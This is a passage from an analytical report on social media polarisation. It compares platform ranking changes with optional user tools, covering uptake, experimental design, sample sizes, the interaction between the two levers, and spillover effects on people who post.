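| 30% | 0.60 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

A more effective tool could in principle make up for low uptake, but 4% is too low. At that uptake, the tool would have to move its users by 37.5 points, about seven times the average effect of deliberate attempts to reduce animosity. Designers who want a large average effect should therefore work on uptake first.

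The 30% uptake target is uncertain because the effect estimated in the Challenge could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 3 points. The tool would need 10% uptake to match a ranking effect of 0.5 points, and 60% to match one of 3 points. Some users might also turn the new ranking off. If one in ten did, its average effect would fall to 1.35 points and the tool would need 27% uptake.

The assumption that an offer has no effect on people who decline it matters most when uptake is low, because nearly everyone then declines. Suppose 4 in every 100 people accept a tool that makes each of them 5 points less polarised, but the pop-up offering it irritates the other 96 and makes each of them 0.1 points more polarised. The users' combined reduction is 20 points and the others' combined increase is 9.6, so the average reduction across all 100 is 0.104 points. Researchers who assumed that the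 pop-up had no effect on those who declined would divide 0.104 by the uptake rate of 0.04 and conclude that the tool reduced its users' polarisation by 2.6 points, about half the true figure.

### Who picks up the tool

People who seek out other views may already be less hostile than those who don't. If so, comparing a tool's users with non-users mixes the tool's effect with differences that were already there.

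In another invented example, 4% of people are curious about the other party and have a thermometer gap of 30 points. Everyone else has a gap of 50. Only the curious people use the tool, which narrows their gap by 5 points.

| Comparison | Average gap, first group | Average gap, second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Everyone offered the tool and everyone not offered it | 49.0 | 49.2 | 0.2 |

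The first comparison makes the tool look five times as effective as it is. That comparison would show a 20-point difference even if the tool did nothing.

The second comparison works if the platform chooses at random who gets the offer. Both groups then contain about the same share of curious people, including some in the group without the offer who would have used the tool if they had had it. The difference of 0.2 points is the intention-to-treat effect, and dividing it by the 4% uptake gives the true effect on users, 5 points. If some people in the group without the offer find the tool anyway, researchers divide by the difference in uptake between the groups instead.

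Having more data does not remove the need for randomisation. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* argues that when platforms choose the weights in their ranking formulas, data from ordinary use give more precise estimates than experiments do, but hidden differences between users bias those estimates in ways that are difficult to correct.

In their study of X, Gauthier and colleagues dealt with selection by analysing people who had been using the chronological feed separately from those who had been using the ranked one. Comparing the opinions of people who had chosen each feed would not have shown the difference between turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

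Detecting a small average effect by randomly offering people a tool requires a very large sample. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 4,400 people in each group to detect an effect of 1.5 points, but about 245,000 to detect one of 0.2 points, and only a platform could run an experiment that large.

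A cheaper method is to advertise the tool and randomly choose half the people who ask for it to get it at once, while the rest get it later. Since everyone in this trial wants the tool, the trial only has to detect the full 5-point effect, which takes about 400 people in each group. Researchers can measure uptake separately and multiply it by this effect to estimate the average effect across all users. However, people who sign up for a study may differ from those who would turn on the tool on their own.

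Neither method shows how the tool would affect people who are not yet interested in it. If the platform raised uptake from 4% to 30% with reminders, most of the tool's users would be people who had needed persuading. Suppose the first 4% improve by 5 points and the other 26% by only 1. The average effect across the platform would be 0.2 + 0.26 = 0.46 points, far short of the 1.5 points expected if all 30% improved by 5. The later users could also improve more than the first 4% if they are more hostile to begin with and so have more room to improve. A platform could learn which is true by randomly varying how strongly it promotes the tool.

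### How many people use optional tools

Figures on uptake are scarce, and most concern tools unrelated to political views. The most relevant comes from the feed-swapping study, in which Saveski and colleagues sent direct messages to 1,600 people who had discussed the 2016 election on Twitter. Only 1.4% of them, about 22 people, used the extension. A button built into Twitter would probably do better, since people wouldn't have to trust a stranger's software. But the people contacted were interested enough in politics to tweet about it, and most Twitter users may be less interested.

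Bluesky is a good place to look for people who want to choose their whole feed. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a custom feed of posts about academic papers, reports that custom feeds are a core part of the app and that users are encouraged to pin them to a navigation bar. Even so, *Bluesky* (2024), a study of the network's structure, found that only 139,000 of its 5 million users (2.8%) had publicly liked a custom feed. That count includes feeds on every subject, including science and furry fandom.

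The true share is probably higher, because people can pin a feed without liking it and pins are private. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) concluded that the better custom feeds were widely used. Both findings can be right, since a feed can have thousands of readers while most people on the network never open a custom feed. A like also doesn't prove that someone still uses a feed, so *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* counts someone as an active consumer only if they have liked both the feed and at least one of its 500 most recent posts.

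The other figures come from Chapman and Steinberg. They complain that some of the companies' published numbers are impossible to interpret, such as TikTok's statement that 2.6 million people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025. Social Media Today put TikTok's European audience at 170 million around that time, so about 1.5% of that audience had used the filters.

| Feature | Who the figure counts | Share |
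|---|---|---|
| Feed-swapping extension | People messaged who went on to use it | 1.4% |
| Bluesky custom feeds | Users who had liked at least one | 2.8% |
| TikTok keyword and hashtag filters | European users who had set one | About 1.5% |
| TikTok screen-time breaks | Users who had adopted them | About 1.5% |
| TikTok sleep reminders | Users who had adopted them | 0.7–1.8% |
| Instagram "Take a Break" | Teenagers who had turned it on | 0.4% |
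| Instagram "Not Interested" | Users over about six months | 0.029% |
| TikTok daily screen-time limit, on by default | Users who had it | 77–91% |

Every figure is below 3% except the one in the last row, for the daily limit, which is far higher because TikTok made the limit a default in 2023. Screen-time tools are not political, and people who ignore a sleep reminder might still be curious about the other party. But the contrast suggests that how a platform introduces a feature can matter more than what the feature does.

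People who have a feature may also get no benefit from it. According to an internal TikTok study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos encouraging them to take a break. Counting everyone who saw one of these videos as having used the feature would greatly overstate how many people paused to think.

Less public information is available about chronological feeds. Since 2023, EU law has required very large platforms to offer a feed without profiling. The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* describes uptake as modest but gives no figure. Instagram brought back its chronological option in 2022, but users had to select it each time or they would see the ranked feed, so few people could have used it out of habit.

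People may also ignore such a feed because it shows them little new. Participants in an interview study, *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), seldom opened the page showing only accounts they followed, because those accounts' posts already appeared in their main feeds. That explanation would not apply to a tool for finding opposing views, because most main feeds don't supply those views the way they supply posts from followed accounts.

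On this evidence, 4% uptake is an optimistic guess for a tool that people have to find themselves. If uptake were 1.4–2.8%, a tool that moved its users 5 points would have an average effect of only 0.07–0.14 points. Reaching 30% would probably require an offer as direct as Levy's, or turning the tool on by default.

### What people say they want

Surveys suggest much more interest in leaving algorithmic feeds. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

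According to Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age. The article suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it, but people who already like the algorithm may just spend more time on social media. A single poll cannot separate the two explanations. The difference matters if the default feed changes, because people who can learn to like one feed may learn to like another.

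In TikTok's internal figures, 20–59% of users, depending on the survey, said they wanted more tools for managing screen time, and 37% knew that such tools existed, but only about 1.5% had adopted breaks. Even if all the adopters came from the 37%, they would be only about 4% of the people who knew. Lack of awareness therefore explains part of the gap between wanting a tool and using it, but telling everyone about a tool would probably still leave uptake far below 30%. The seven steps might explain some of the rest.

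Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other platforms have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer chronological feeds but engage less when they get them. Lower engagement does not show that users are wrong about what they want, since someone might prefer a chronological feed because it is easier to put down.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has a stronger argument. He told journalists in Australia that without the algorithm, satisfaction falls sharply and engagement can drop by up to 50%, The Next Web reports. He said this happens because brands and publishers post often and crowd out everyone else. The 50% is much larger than the 10% fall in time spent on Instagram in the 2020 experiment, but the two figures measure different things, and Instagram has changed since then. People who turn off the algorithm may also have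 already wanted to use Instagram less, in which case the feed change would not have caused the whole drop.

The behaviour of people who switched feeds cannot explain why others did not. A large fall in engagement among those who switched therefore doesn't support The Next Web's reply that low uptake in Europe may show how well platforms have hidden the option. It would be better to ask a random share of users directly which feed they want and see how many change.

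Australia's parliament passed online safety laws in November 2026 that include a choice over algorithms, as Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports. The draft would have required platforms to prompt users to turn ranking off. If the final rules do the same, uptake in Australia may soon show how many people choose another feed when they don't have to look for it.

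None of this would measure how many people want to read their political opponents' views. Someone may want a chronological feed to see more of her friends' posts, so the 46% in YouGov's poll is a poor forecast of how many people would use a tool that shows opposing views.

### What to report for each lever

A fair evaluation would report the same five things for both levers, although the details differ.

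| | Ranking change | Optional tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of users whose feeds changed, and share who turned the change off | Share who saw the offer, who tried the tool, and who still use it months later |
| Effect per person | Average effect on everyone assigned to the new ranking | Average effect on everyone offered the tool, and on its users |
| Duration | Effect while the ranking is in place, and after it ends | Effect while people use the tool, and after they stop |
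| Side effects | Changes in time spent, user experience and political opinions | Irritation among people who decline, and angrier or narrower feeds among users |
| Who bears them | Users who did not ask for the change, authors who lose readers, and the platform if people spend less time on it | Mainly users, together with anyone who maintains the tool |

The length of a test can greatly change the comparison. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* describes a Facebook test of a partly chronological feed in which time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. The later experiment found a 20% fall over three months, so a short trial would have made the effect on time spent look much smaller than it was.

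A short trial may overstate a tool's benefit. Single-session treatments for animosity lose about three quarters of their effect within a week. If people tried the invented tool once and its effect faded as quickly, the 5-point reduction would shrink to 1.25 points, and the average across everyone offered it would fall from 0.2 points to 0.05. A tool that people use every week might keep its effect, so evaluators need to know how many users come back.

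Some people may also forget that they have made a choice. Social Media Today quotes Mosseri as saying that when Instagram tested a feed showing only followed accounts, some users were happy, others forgot they were in it, and people in the test used Instagram less and less over time. A tool that stays on after people forget about it may keep working without further effort from them, but the evaluator should not count them as people who keep choosing it.

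Average effects can also hide who gains and who loses. An average improvement of 0.2 points could mean that four people in 100 improved by 5 points and nobody else changed, or that ten improved by 5 points while another ten became 3 points more hostile. A platform might accept some risk of the second outcome from a tool that people chose and can stop using. It should require stronger evidence of safety before taking that risk with a ranking change, because the people who became more hostile would not have asked for the change.

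## Measuring the two levers together

Even accurate measurements of each lever alone may not predict the combined effect of the two, because the posts a person sees depend on both her own choices and the ranking. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) provides the best evidence on this, from a 2018 experiment on Facebook.

### An offer to follow the other side

Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users through advertisements and surveyed them. At the end of the survey, he invited a random third to follow up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC and the New York Times, and another third to follow up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and the Wall Street Journal. The rest got no offer. Participants could accept with one click on Facebook's usual "Like Page" button. They got no reward for accepting, and could ignore the outlets' posts or unfollow them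 later.

Of those who got an offer, 53% subscribed to at least one outlet. People accepted like-minded outlets more often (59%) than opposing ones (48%). In the next two weeks, people whom Levy had offered opposing outlets visited those outlets' websites about 3.0 times, compared with 1.7 times for people without an offer.

About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey. The table shows how much less polarised people offered opposing outlets were than people offered like-minded ones. The first column is the intention-to-treat effect and the second is the treatment-on-the-treated effect.

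| Measure | Everyone offered | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation index | 0.03 SD | 0.06 SD |
| Thermometer gap between the parties | 0.58 points | 0.96 points |

The thermometer result is significant only at the 10% level. The index gives a clearer result because it adds four other measures, including how hard people find it to see things from each party's point of view. Political opinions did not detectably change.

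Since the table compares two kinds of offer, the difference could come from opposing news lowering the index, like-minded news raising it, or both. Compared with no offer, opposing outlets lowered the index by 0.028 standard deviations and like-minded outlets raised it by only 0.005, so most of the difference seems to come from the opposing news. But 49% of people without an offer answered the second survey, compared with 46% of those with one. Once Levy allows for the largest bias this imbalance could have caused, the effect of opposing outlets might be zero.

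### Why fewer opposing posts appeared

Accepting an offer did not guarantee that people saw the posts. AEA's *The Facebook filter bubble* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, gives the example of a liberal who follows MSNBC and sees more of its posts than a liberal who follows Fox News sees of Fox's. To explain the gap, Levy splits exposure into three parts:

posts seen = subscriptions × share of the feed that the algorithm gives each one × total posts in the feed.

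Levy's *Online Appendix* gives the numbers for 1,059 people whose feeds he could observe through a browser extension for two weeks.

| | Opposing outlets offered | Like-minded outlets offered |
|---|---|---|
| New subscriptions per person | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| Share of the feed per subscription | 0.97% | 1.43% |
| Total posts seen in two weeks | 2,043 | 2,292 |
| Posts from the offered outlets | 30 | 67 |

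All three parts are lower for opposing outlets. To find out how much each contributes to the gap of about 36 posts, Levy starts from the first column and raises one part at a time to its level in the second.

| Part raised to the like-minded level | Extra posts | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's share | 14.4 | 39.7% |
| Subscriptions | 10.0 | 27.4% |
| Total use of Facebook | 3.7 | 10.1% |
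| Combinations of these | 8.3 | 22.8% |

The last row exists because the parts multiply. Raising two of them together adds more posts than raising each one separately.

The algorithm makes the largest contribution, but its lead over subscriptions is uncertain. Each subscription to a like-minded outlet got an extra 0.46% of the feed, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.14% to 0.78%. The algorithm's contribution could therefore range from about 4 to 24 posts.

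Levy points out that the ranking responds to what users have done before, so the algorithm's part also reflects their own interests, and the calculation does not show that Facebook set out to hide opposing views. People saw about twice as many posts from like-minded outlets as from opposing ones in the first week, and about 2.4 times as many in the second. The ranking seems to have adapted to the outlets people preferred. Levy randomised the offers but not the ranking, so the figure of 14.4 posts is an estimate of what would happen if Facebook treated both kinds of outlet alike and people behaved as before.

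### How exposure multiplies

Suppose Anna follows one opposing outlet and her feed shows her 2 of its posts a week. If a tool leads her to follow two more such outlets, she sees 6 posts. If the platform instead changes its ranking to show twice as many posts from each opposing outlet, she sees 4. With both changes, she follows three outlets and sees 4 posts from each, or 12 in all. Adding the separate gains of 4 and 2 to the original 2 posts would give only 8.

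Ben follows no opposing outlets. The same tool persuades him to follow two.

| Opposing posts a week | Neither lever | Tool only | Ranking change only | Both | Prediction from adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Ben | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

The difference between the last two columns is the interaction, the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. It is 4 posts in both cases.

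Ben's row illustrates Levy's main practical conclusion. If people follow only outlets from their own side, a more balanced algorithm has few posts from the other side to show them, so a platform that wants to broaden their reading may also have to encourage them to follow other outlets. Likewise, a tool that gets people to follow opposing outlets achieves little if the algorithm ranks those outlets' posts too low for people to see them.

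The multiplying effect is weaker in Levy's data than in the invented example. If people offered opposing outlets had the like-minded level of subscriptions, their exposure would rise from 30 posts to 40. If they had the like-minded share of the feed instead, it would rise to 45. With both, it would rise to 59, compared with 55 if the two increases were only added together. This bonus is small because both changes are moderate. Subscriptions rise by 33% and the share by 48%, and multiplying these gives a bonus of about 16% of the original 30 posts. For Anna, the tool adds 200% and the ranking adds 100%, so the bonus is 200% of her original 2 posts.

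The formula also assumes that people see an outlet's posts only if they follow it. That was roughly true of Facebook in 2018, when the feed consisted mostly of posts from friends, followed pages and advertisers. Platforms now fill much of the feed with posts from accounts the user does not follow, so a ranking change can show Ben opposing posts even if he never subscribes to anything. If the ranker inserted three opposing posts a week, he would see three more whether or not he used the tool. How much each lever multiplies the other's effect therefore depends on which ranking change the platform makes.

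How much a ranking change adds to a tool may also depend on who uses the tool. Levy found that, among people who received no offer, the posts in the feed were no more one-sided than the outlets they already followed, which is puzzling if the algorithm filters out opposing news. His explanation is that people who follow an opposing outlet unprompted tend to be especially interested in it, so the algorithm keeps showing it to them. If so, the algorithm filters out less opposing news for volunteers who seek out a tool than for people who accept an unexpected offer, and a ranking change would add less for the volunteers.

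### From posts to feelings

Seeing twelve opposing posts may not change Anna's feelings six times as much as seeing two. She may learn most of what she did not know about her opponents from the first few, and later ones may repeat it. Suppose that each doubling of opposing posts narrows her thermometer gap by 1 point. The ranking change doubles her posts from 2 to 4 without the tool and from 6 to 12 with it, so it narrows the gap by 1 point either way. The effects of the ranking change and the tool on her feelings therefore add, even though their effects on her exposure multiply. If posts beyond the sixth had no effect, the ranking change would not narrow the gap once she had the tool.

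There is some evidence of diminishing returns. *Why Depolarization is Hard* found that giving people several treatments in one sitting did not reduce animosity much more than giving them one. Those treatments were brief lessons and appeals, though, and posts spread over months may work differently. If returns diminish, Levy's offers should have worked less well on people who already saw more opposing news. He did not find this, but the overall effect was so small that a difference between subgroups would have been hard to detect.

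He also estimates that the thermometer gap would narrow by 3.94 points if half the partisan news in people's Facebook feeds came from the other side, and by 0.24–0.62 points if the feed matched the mix of news they read elsewhere. Both figures assume that the effect grows in proportion to exposure, and the underlying estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The larger figure is therefore a poor forecast of what a platform would gain by using both levers heavily.

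Seeing more news from the other side can also mean seeing more extreme material. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports an experiment in which people who read such news became colder towards those who disagreed with them on several issues, including immigration, but not towards the opposing party. Levy's participants were more likely to accept subscriptions to outlets they considered moderate. If a new ranking favoured the most extreme posts from those outlets, combining it with the subscriptions could make people more hostile than the subscriptions alone would.

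### When the levers help or hinder each other

The two levers can be what economists call complements, where each is worth more when the other is present, or substitutes, where each is worth less.

A tool and a ranking change are complements when each removes an obstacle that the other cannot. For example, the tool can suggest outlets to follow, and the ranking change can let their posts through. A tool may also influence the ranking by itself. *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models*, which tested bots that encourage people to read news, predicts that the algorithm will treat following a news account as a sign of interest and recommend more news. This effect may not be reliable. In the second week of Levy's study, the feed moved further towards like-minded outlets even though people had subscribed to opposing ones, presumably because their clicks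 counted for more than their subscriptions.

The two levers are substitutes when they have the same effect. Someone whose feed already contains thoughtful posts from opponents has less reason to press a button for more, so a good ranking change could reduce uptake of the tool. The levers may also compete for space in the feed. Levy found that people who already followed many news outlets accepted more opposing ones but saw fewer posts from them, probably because more outlets were competing for places. A ranking change that inserts news would take up some of the same places.

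Sometimes one lever undoes the other. If a liberal uses a tool to follow Fox News just as the platform starts to demote moral outrage, many of the posts she asked for may disappear from her feed. That could improve her feelings about Republicans, but she may conclude that the tool is broken. In some tools, such as the sliders that Liu and colleagues tested, the user's settings are part of the ranking formula, so any change to the formula changes what the tool does.

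Both levers could also lead people to use the platform less. In Levy's experiment, participants offered opposing outlets saw about 11% fewer posts in total than those offered like-minded ones, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. The exposure formula multiplies the other terms by total use. If the tool and the ranking change each reduced Anna's use by 10%, she would see 81% as many posts as before, and her 12 opposing posts would fall to fewer than 10.

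### An experiment with four groups

To measure an interaction, a platform can randomly assign users to four groups. One keeps the old feed with no offer, one gets the new ranking, one gets an offer of the tool, and one gets both. Statisticians call this a factorial design. The interaction is then

(reduction with both) − (reduction with the ranking alone) − (reduction with the tool alone),

where each reduction is measured against the first group.

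In an invented example, the thermometer gap averages 50.0 points with neither lever, 48.5 with the new ranking and 49.8 with an offer of the tool. The ranking alone therefore reduces the gap by 1.5 points, and the offer alone by 0.2. The table shows four possible results for the group that gets both.

| Gap with both | Reduction with both | Interaction | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.9 | 2.1 | +0.4 | Complements |
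| 48.3 | 1.7 | 0 | The effects add |
| 48.5 | 1.5 | −0.2 | Full substitutes |
| 48.9 | 1.1 | −0.6 | Conflict |

Separate trials of the two levers would give the same results in all four cases, a reduction of 1.5 points for the ranking and 0.2 for the tool, and would support launching both. But in the third case the tool adds nothing once the new ranking is in place, and in the fourth it cancels more than a quarter of the ranking's benefit. The main argument for joint evaluation is that a platform adopting both levers needs to know what each adds when the other is present, and a trial under the old conditions doesn't measure that.

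Standard persuasion experiments show one group a video and another group something else, with no way to avoid either. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a report on YouTube experiments, argues that such designs measure the supply of content but neglect how it interacts with what people choose. That limits their value where people mostly select their own content. Research has likewise found that the effects of partisan cable news depend on what viewers prefer to watch. A ranking change alters supply and an optional tool responds to demand, so a four-group experiment can examine both.

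The design also shows how the interaction arises. The platform can compare uptake between the two groups offered the tool to see whether the new ranking made people less interested in it. It can also count the opposing posts that people saw in all four groups to see whether exposure multiplied, regardless of how their feelings changed.

### How many people it takes

Detecting an interaction requires far more people than detecting the effect of one lever. We can see why by measuring polarisation in standard deviations, so that one person's answer has a variance of 1. The variance of a group's average is then 1 divided by the number of people in the group.

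A trial of one lever splits N people into two groups of N/2 and subtracts one average from the other. The variances add:

2/N + 2/N = 4/N.

A four-group experiment has N/4 people in each group, and the interaction combines all four averages:

4/N + 4/N + 4/N + 4/N = 16/N.

This variance is four times as large, so the four-group experiment needs four times as many people to measure the interaction as precisely as the simpler trial measures one effect.

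For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is the square root of the variance. For an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, the size of Levy's result for everyone offered, the totals are

- one lever: N = 4 × 2.8² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 35,000
- interaction: N = 16 × 2.8² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 139,000.

An interaction between the two levers would be large if it matched the effect of one lever alone. Detecting an interaction half that size would require an experiment with about 558,000 people.

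These totals assume that researchers know nothing about participants beforehand. Asking the same questions before the experiment greatly reduces the number of participants needed, because people who were hostile at the start mostly remain so, and researchers can adjust for that. Levy's effect of 0.028 has a standard error of 0.012 with such an adjustment, whereas the size of his groups implies about 0.019 without it. The same gain in precision would reduce the 139,000 to about 57,000. But only 47% of his participants answered the second survey, so a similar study would have to recruit about 120,000 people, more than three times as many as he did.

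Low uptake makes the problem much worse. Suppose only 4% of people offered a tool use it, and the new ranking improves its effect on those users by 5 points. The interaction averaged over everyone offered the tool is then 0.2 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an interaction that small would take nearly 2 million people.

### Experiments so far

No published experiment appears to have put people into these four groups to test a ranking change and an optional tool together, though a few come close.

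*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on the joint effect of personalising a ranking and rewarding engagement in it. The combination increased audience polarisation and the reading of ideologically extreme material. This is a reason to study feed features together, but both features are part of the ranking, and users cannot choose either.

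Bail's 2018 experiment on Twitter involved both levers, in a way. Levy notes that the researchers paid people to follow a bot that retweeted their political opponents, and also asked them to turn off Twitter's ranking so that the bot's posts would reach them. The experiment did not test the bot with the ranking still on, so it can't establish whether the backlash among Republicans came from a conflict between the two levers. The payments or the choice of accounts could equally explain it.

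The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not test the two levers together either, because it offered no optional tool. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point reduction with Levy's 0.96 points, but the two figures measure different things. Levy's figure is the difference between the effects of opposing and like-minded outlets among people who subscribed to them, and it falls to 0.58 when everyone offered outlets is included. The 1.5 points is the difference between everyone assigned to a new ranking and people whose feeds did not change.

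A fairer comparison uses the indexes, includes everyone assigned, and takes an unchanged feed as the baseline in both cases. On that basis, Levy's opposing outlets reduced polarisation by 0.028 standard deviations and the new rankings reduced it by 0.027. The closeness of these figures is partly a coincidence, because the indexes contain different questions and Levy's comparison is weakened by the uneven response to his second survey. The figures also don't show whether combining the levers would reduce polarisation by about 0.06 or by no more than one lever does alone.

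### Whether a joint test is worth the cost

One objection to joint tests is that they cost too much. Outside researchers struggle to keep even a few thousand people in a study for months, as the Challenge did. An experiment on 139,000 people might find only that the interaction is too small to matter, which is possible given the 59 posts against 55 in Levy's data. The money might be better spent on a larger trial of one promising ranking.

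This objection is mostly right for outside researchers who want to measure feelings. It is weaker for platforms, which routinely test changes on random samples of users and already record what those users see. Their main extra cost would be the surveys.

The four-group design also needs fewer people than two separate trials. Of 35,000 people, half get the new ranking and, independently, half are offered the tool. The experiment can therefore measure each lever's average effect as precisely as a trial of 35,000 people devoted to that lever alone, whereas two such trials would need 70,000. It also estimates the interaction between the levers, but only precisely enough to reveal a severe conflict, not a mild one. However, each lever's average effect combines two situations that may differ. In the conflict row of the earlier table, the tool narrows the gap by 0.2 points under the old ranking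 and widens it by 0.4 under the new one. The average is a widening of 0.1, which does not match the tool's effect under either ranking.

Researchers can also begin with exposure, which takes fewer participants to study than feelings. Levy needed only 1,059 people to detect that the algorithm treated opposing outlets differently. If a small four-group trial found that the tool and the new ranking together showed people no more opposing posts than either did alone, there would be little point in paying for a huge survey to look for complementary effects of greater exposure. If combining them multiplied exposure, the survey would be easier to justify.

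Another way to reduce the sample size is to study only people who ask for the tool and make a random half of them wait for it, under either the old ranking or the new one. About 20,000 people would then be enough to detect an interaction of 2 points, though the result would apply only to volunteers.

Experiments with simulated users cost even less. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 13,835 people of different ages, genders and levels of education. Each simulated user scrolled through 20 feeds of 40 real tweets and could like, repost or comment on them, or follow their authors. News received 1.1% of these actions in an unaltered feed, 7.6% after the researchers added two news posts, and 40.8% when they also moved those two posts to the first and third places. Adding news and moving it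 up seem to reinforce each other strongly, but the interaction can't be calculated because the study had no group in which existing news was moved up without any being added, though simulating one would cost almost nothing.

Simulations can help to choose which combinations to test on people, but they are a poor substitute for the trial itself, at least for polarisation. Li and colleagues present their method as a first screen before human experiments, and they measured engagement with news, not feelings about a party. When a language model simulates a user liking a news post at the top of a feed, that does not show that a Republican would think better of Democrats after reading it.

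Finally, a platform often does not need to know the interaction. If it has already adopted a new ranking and is deciding whether to add a tool, it can offer the tool to a random half of users under that ranking. This ordinary two-group trial measures what the tool adds in the conditions where people will use it. Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations this way takes 35,000 people, compared with 139,000 for an interaction of the same size. The result holds only while the ranking stays roughly the same, so the platform would have to repeat the trial after a major change to the feed.

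## Effects on people who post and on people who use no tool

Almost all the experiments described so far changed some users' feeds and compared those users with others on the same platform. This comparison assumes that changing one user's feed doesn't affect anyone else. But users in one group may read posts shared by users in the other, and both groups read posts by politicians and journalists who compete for an audience. If a platform demoted hostile posts for everyone, politicians and journalists might start to write differently, which would also affect what people who had never changed a setting read.

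A trial with a few thousand participants can't detect whether a ranking change affects what people post. A senator with a million followers loses almost no readers when researchers demote hostile posts for 5,000 people, so she has no reason to change her tone. If she did change it, the control group would read her milder posts too, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the improvement. For the same reasons, the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram could not show whether Meta's emergency measures affected what people posted.

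In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) describes engagement ranking as a selection environment. It rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones, and the supply of posts available to everyone gradually changes. He argues that this is why the risks can be serious even though results on short-term persuasion are mixed. His article is a commentary on misinformation, but the reasoning applies equally well to hostility.

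The supply of posts can also change without the people who post learning anything. Törnberg (2026), in *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, argues that competition for attention makes outrageous politicians more successful, while those who don't suit the medium become less visible. He concludes that the large exposure experiments measured the wrong thing. That goes too far, because demoting hostile posts on X did change readers' feelings, and Clementson himself treats the effect on readers as an important question.

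### When hostility stops paying

In an invented example, a politician can write a hostile post that gets 1,200 views or a civil one that gets 1,000. Demotion halves the hostile post's views among the users it covers. If c is the share of users covered, then

views of the hostile post = 1,200 × (1 − c ÷ 2).

| Share of users covered | Hostile post | Civil post | Which gets more views |
|---|---|---|---|
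| 0% | 1,200 | 1,000 | Hostile |
| 5% | 1,170 | 1,000 | Hostile |
| One third | 1,000 | 1,000 | Equal |
| 50% | 900 | 1,000 | Civil |
| 100% | 600 | 1,000 | Civil |

If 5% of users turn on a tool that demotes hostile posts, their feeds become calmer, but the politician still gains 170 views by being hostile. At the 1.4–2.8% uptake of some real tools, the hostile post would lose only 8–17 views. A ranking change that covers everyone cuts the hostile post to 600 views, so the civil post does much better.

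The tipping point of one third assumes, among other things, that the civil post gains none of the views the hostile post loses. If it gained all of them, the two posts would have equal views at a coverage of one sixth. If the hostile post instead started with 2,000 views, they would have equal views only when demotion covered everyone.

The example also assumes that covered users are typical readers. People who choose a tool to calm their feeds may already have been reading few hostile posts. If they are 5% of users but account for only 2% of the hostile post's views, the post loses 12 views instead of 30.

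Finally, the politician in the example cares only about views. Real authors may want donations or angry replies, or may refuse to insult anyone no matter how much they would gain. They would therefore respond at different levels of coverage. A few might become more civil at 5%, while some never would at any level.

### From one reader to the next

Readers also affect each other. If Anna becomes less hostile, she may stop sharing insults with Ben. Her reactions also influence how the software ranks posts for other people. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models the feedback loop between users' behaviour and the visibility of posts. In the model, giving more weight to likes or reshares amplifies misinformation and polarisation.

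Suppose a new ranking directly makes everyone 1.5 points less polarised, and each person also moves by a fifth of the average change among the people whose posts they read. The first round of spillovers adds 0.3 points, the next adds 0.06, and so on. The total effect is 1.5 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or about 1.9 points, but a small trial would find only the direct effect of 1.5 points.

The same spillovers would raise the average effect of the hypothetical tool described earlier, which had 4% uptake, from 0.2 points to 0.25. Someone who never used the tool would become 0.05 points less polarised.

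That figure assumes that the tool's users write 4% of what other people read. If the same 4% of people wrote 40% of what others read, everyone else would become 0.5 points less polarised, ten times the original figure. Saveski and colleagues suggest that a small group of committed people may be enough to reduce animosity, which is possible if the group is influential.

However, the people who used Saveski's feed-swapping extension had a median of 294 followers, so few of them probably had that kind of influence. The people whose posts do the most to inflame politics may also be the least interested in such a tool. A platform could test the idea by offering the tool to a random selection of widely read accounts and then surveying their followers.

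### What X rewards

There is good evidence that hostile posts attract attention. Petrova (2026), in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, reports on an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, in which partisan attacks drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026) studied ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger for attention) among Japanese users of X. Ragebait tended to spread faster than other posts and drew angrier replies. Neither result shows how much of the effect comes from ranking and how much from readers' own preference for conflict.

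Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (August 2026) examined the ranking more directly in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users of X about their personal values and had a language model label posts for 19 values, such as caring and tradition. They then checked which posts from followed accounts the algorithm promoted into the main feed. News outlets presented this as a study of ragebait, but its measurements were broader than that.

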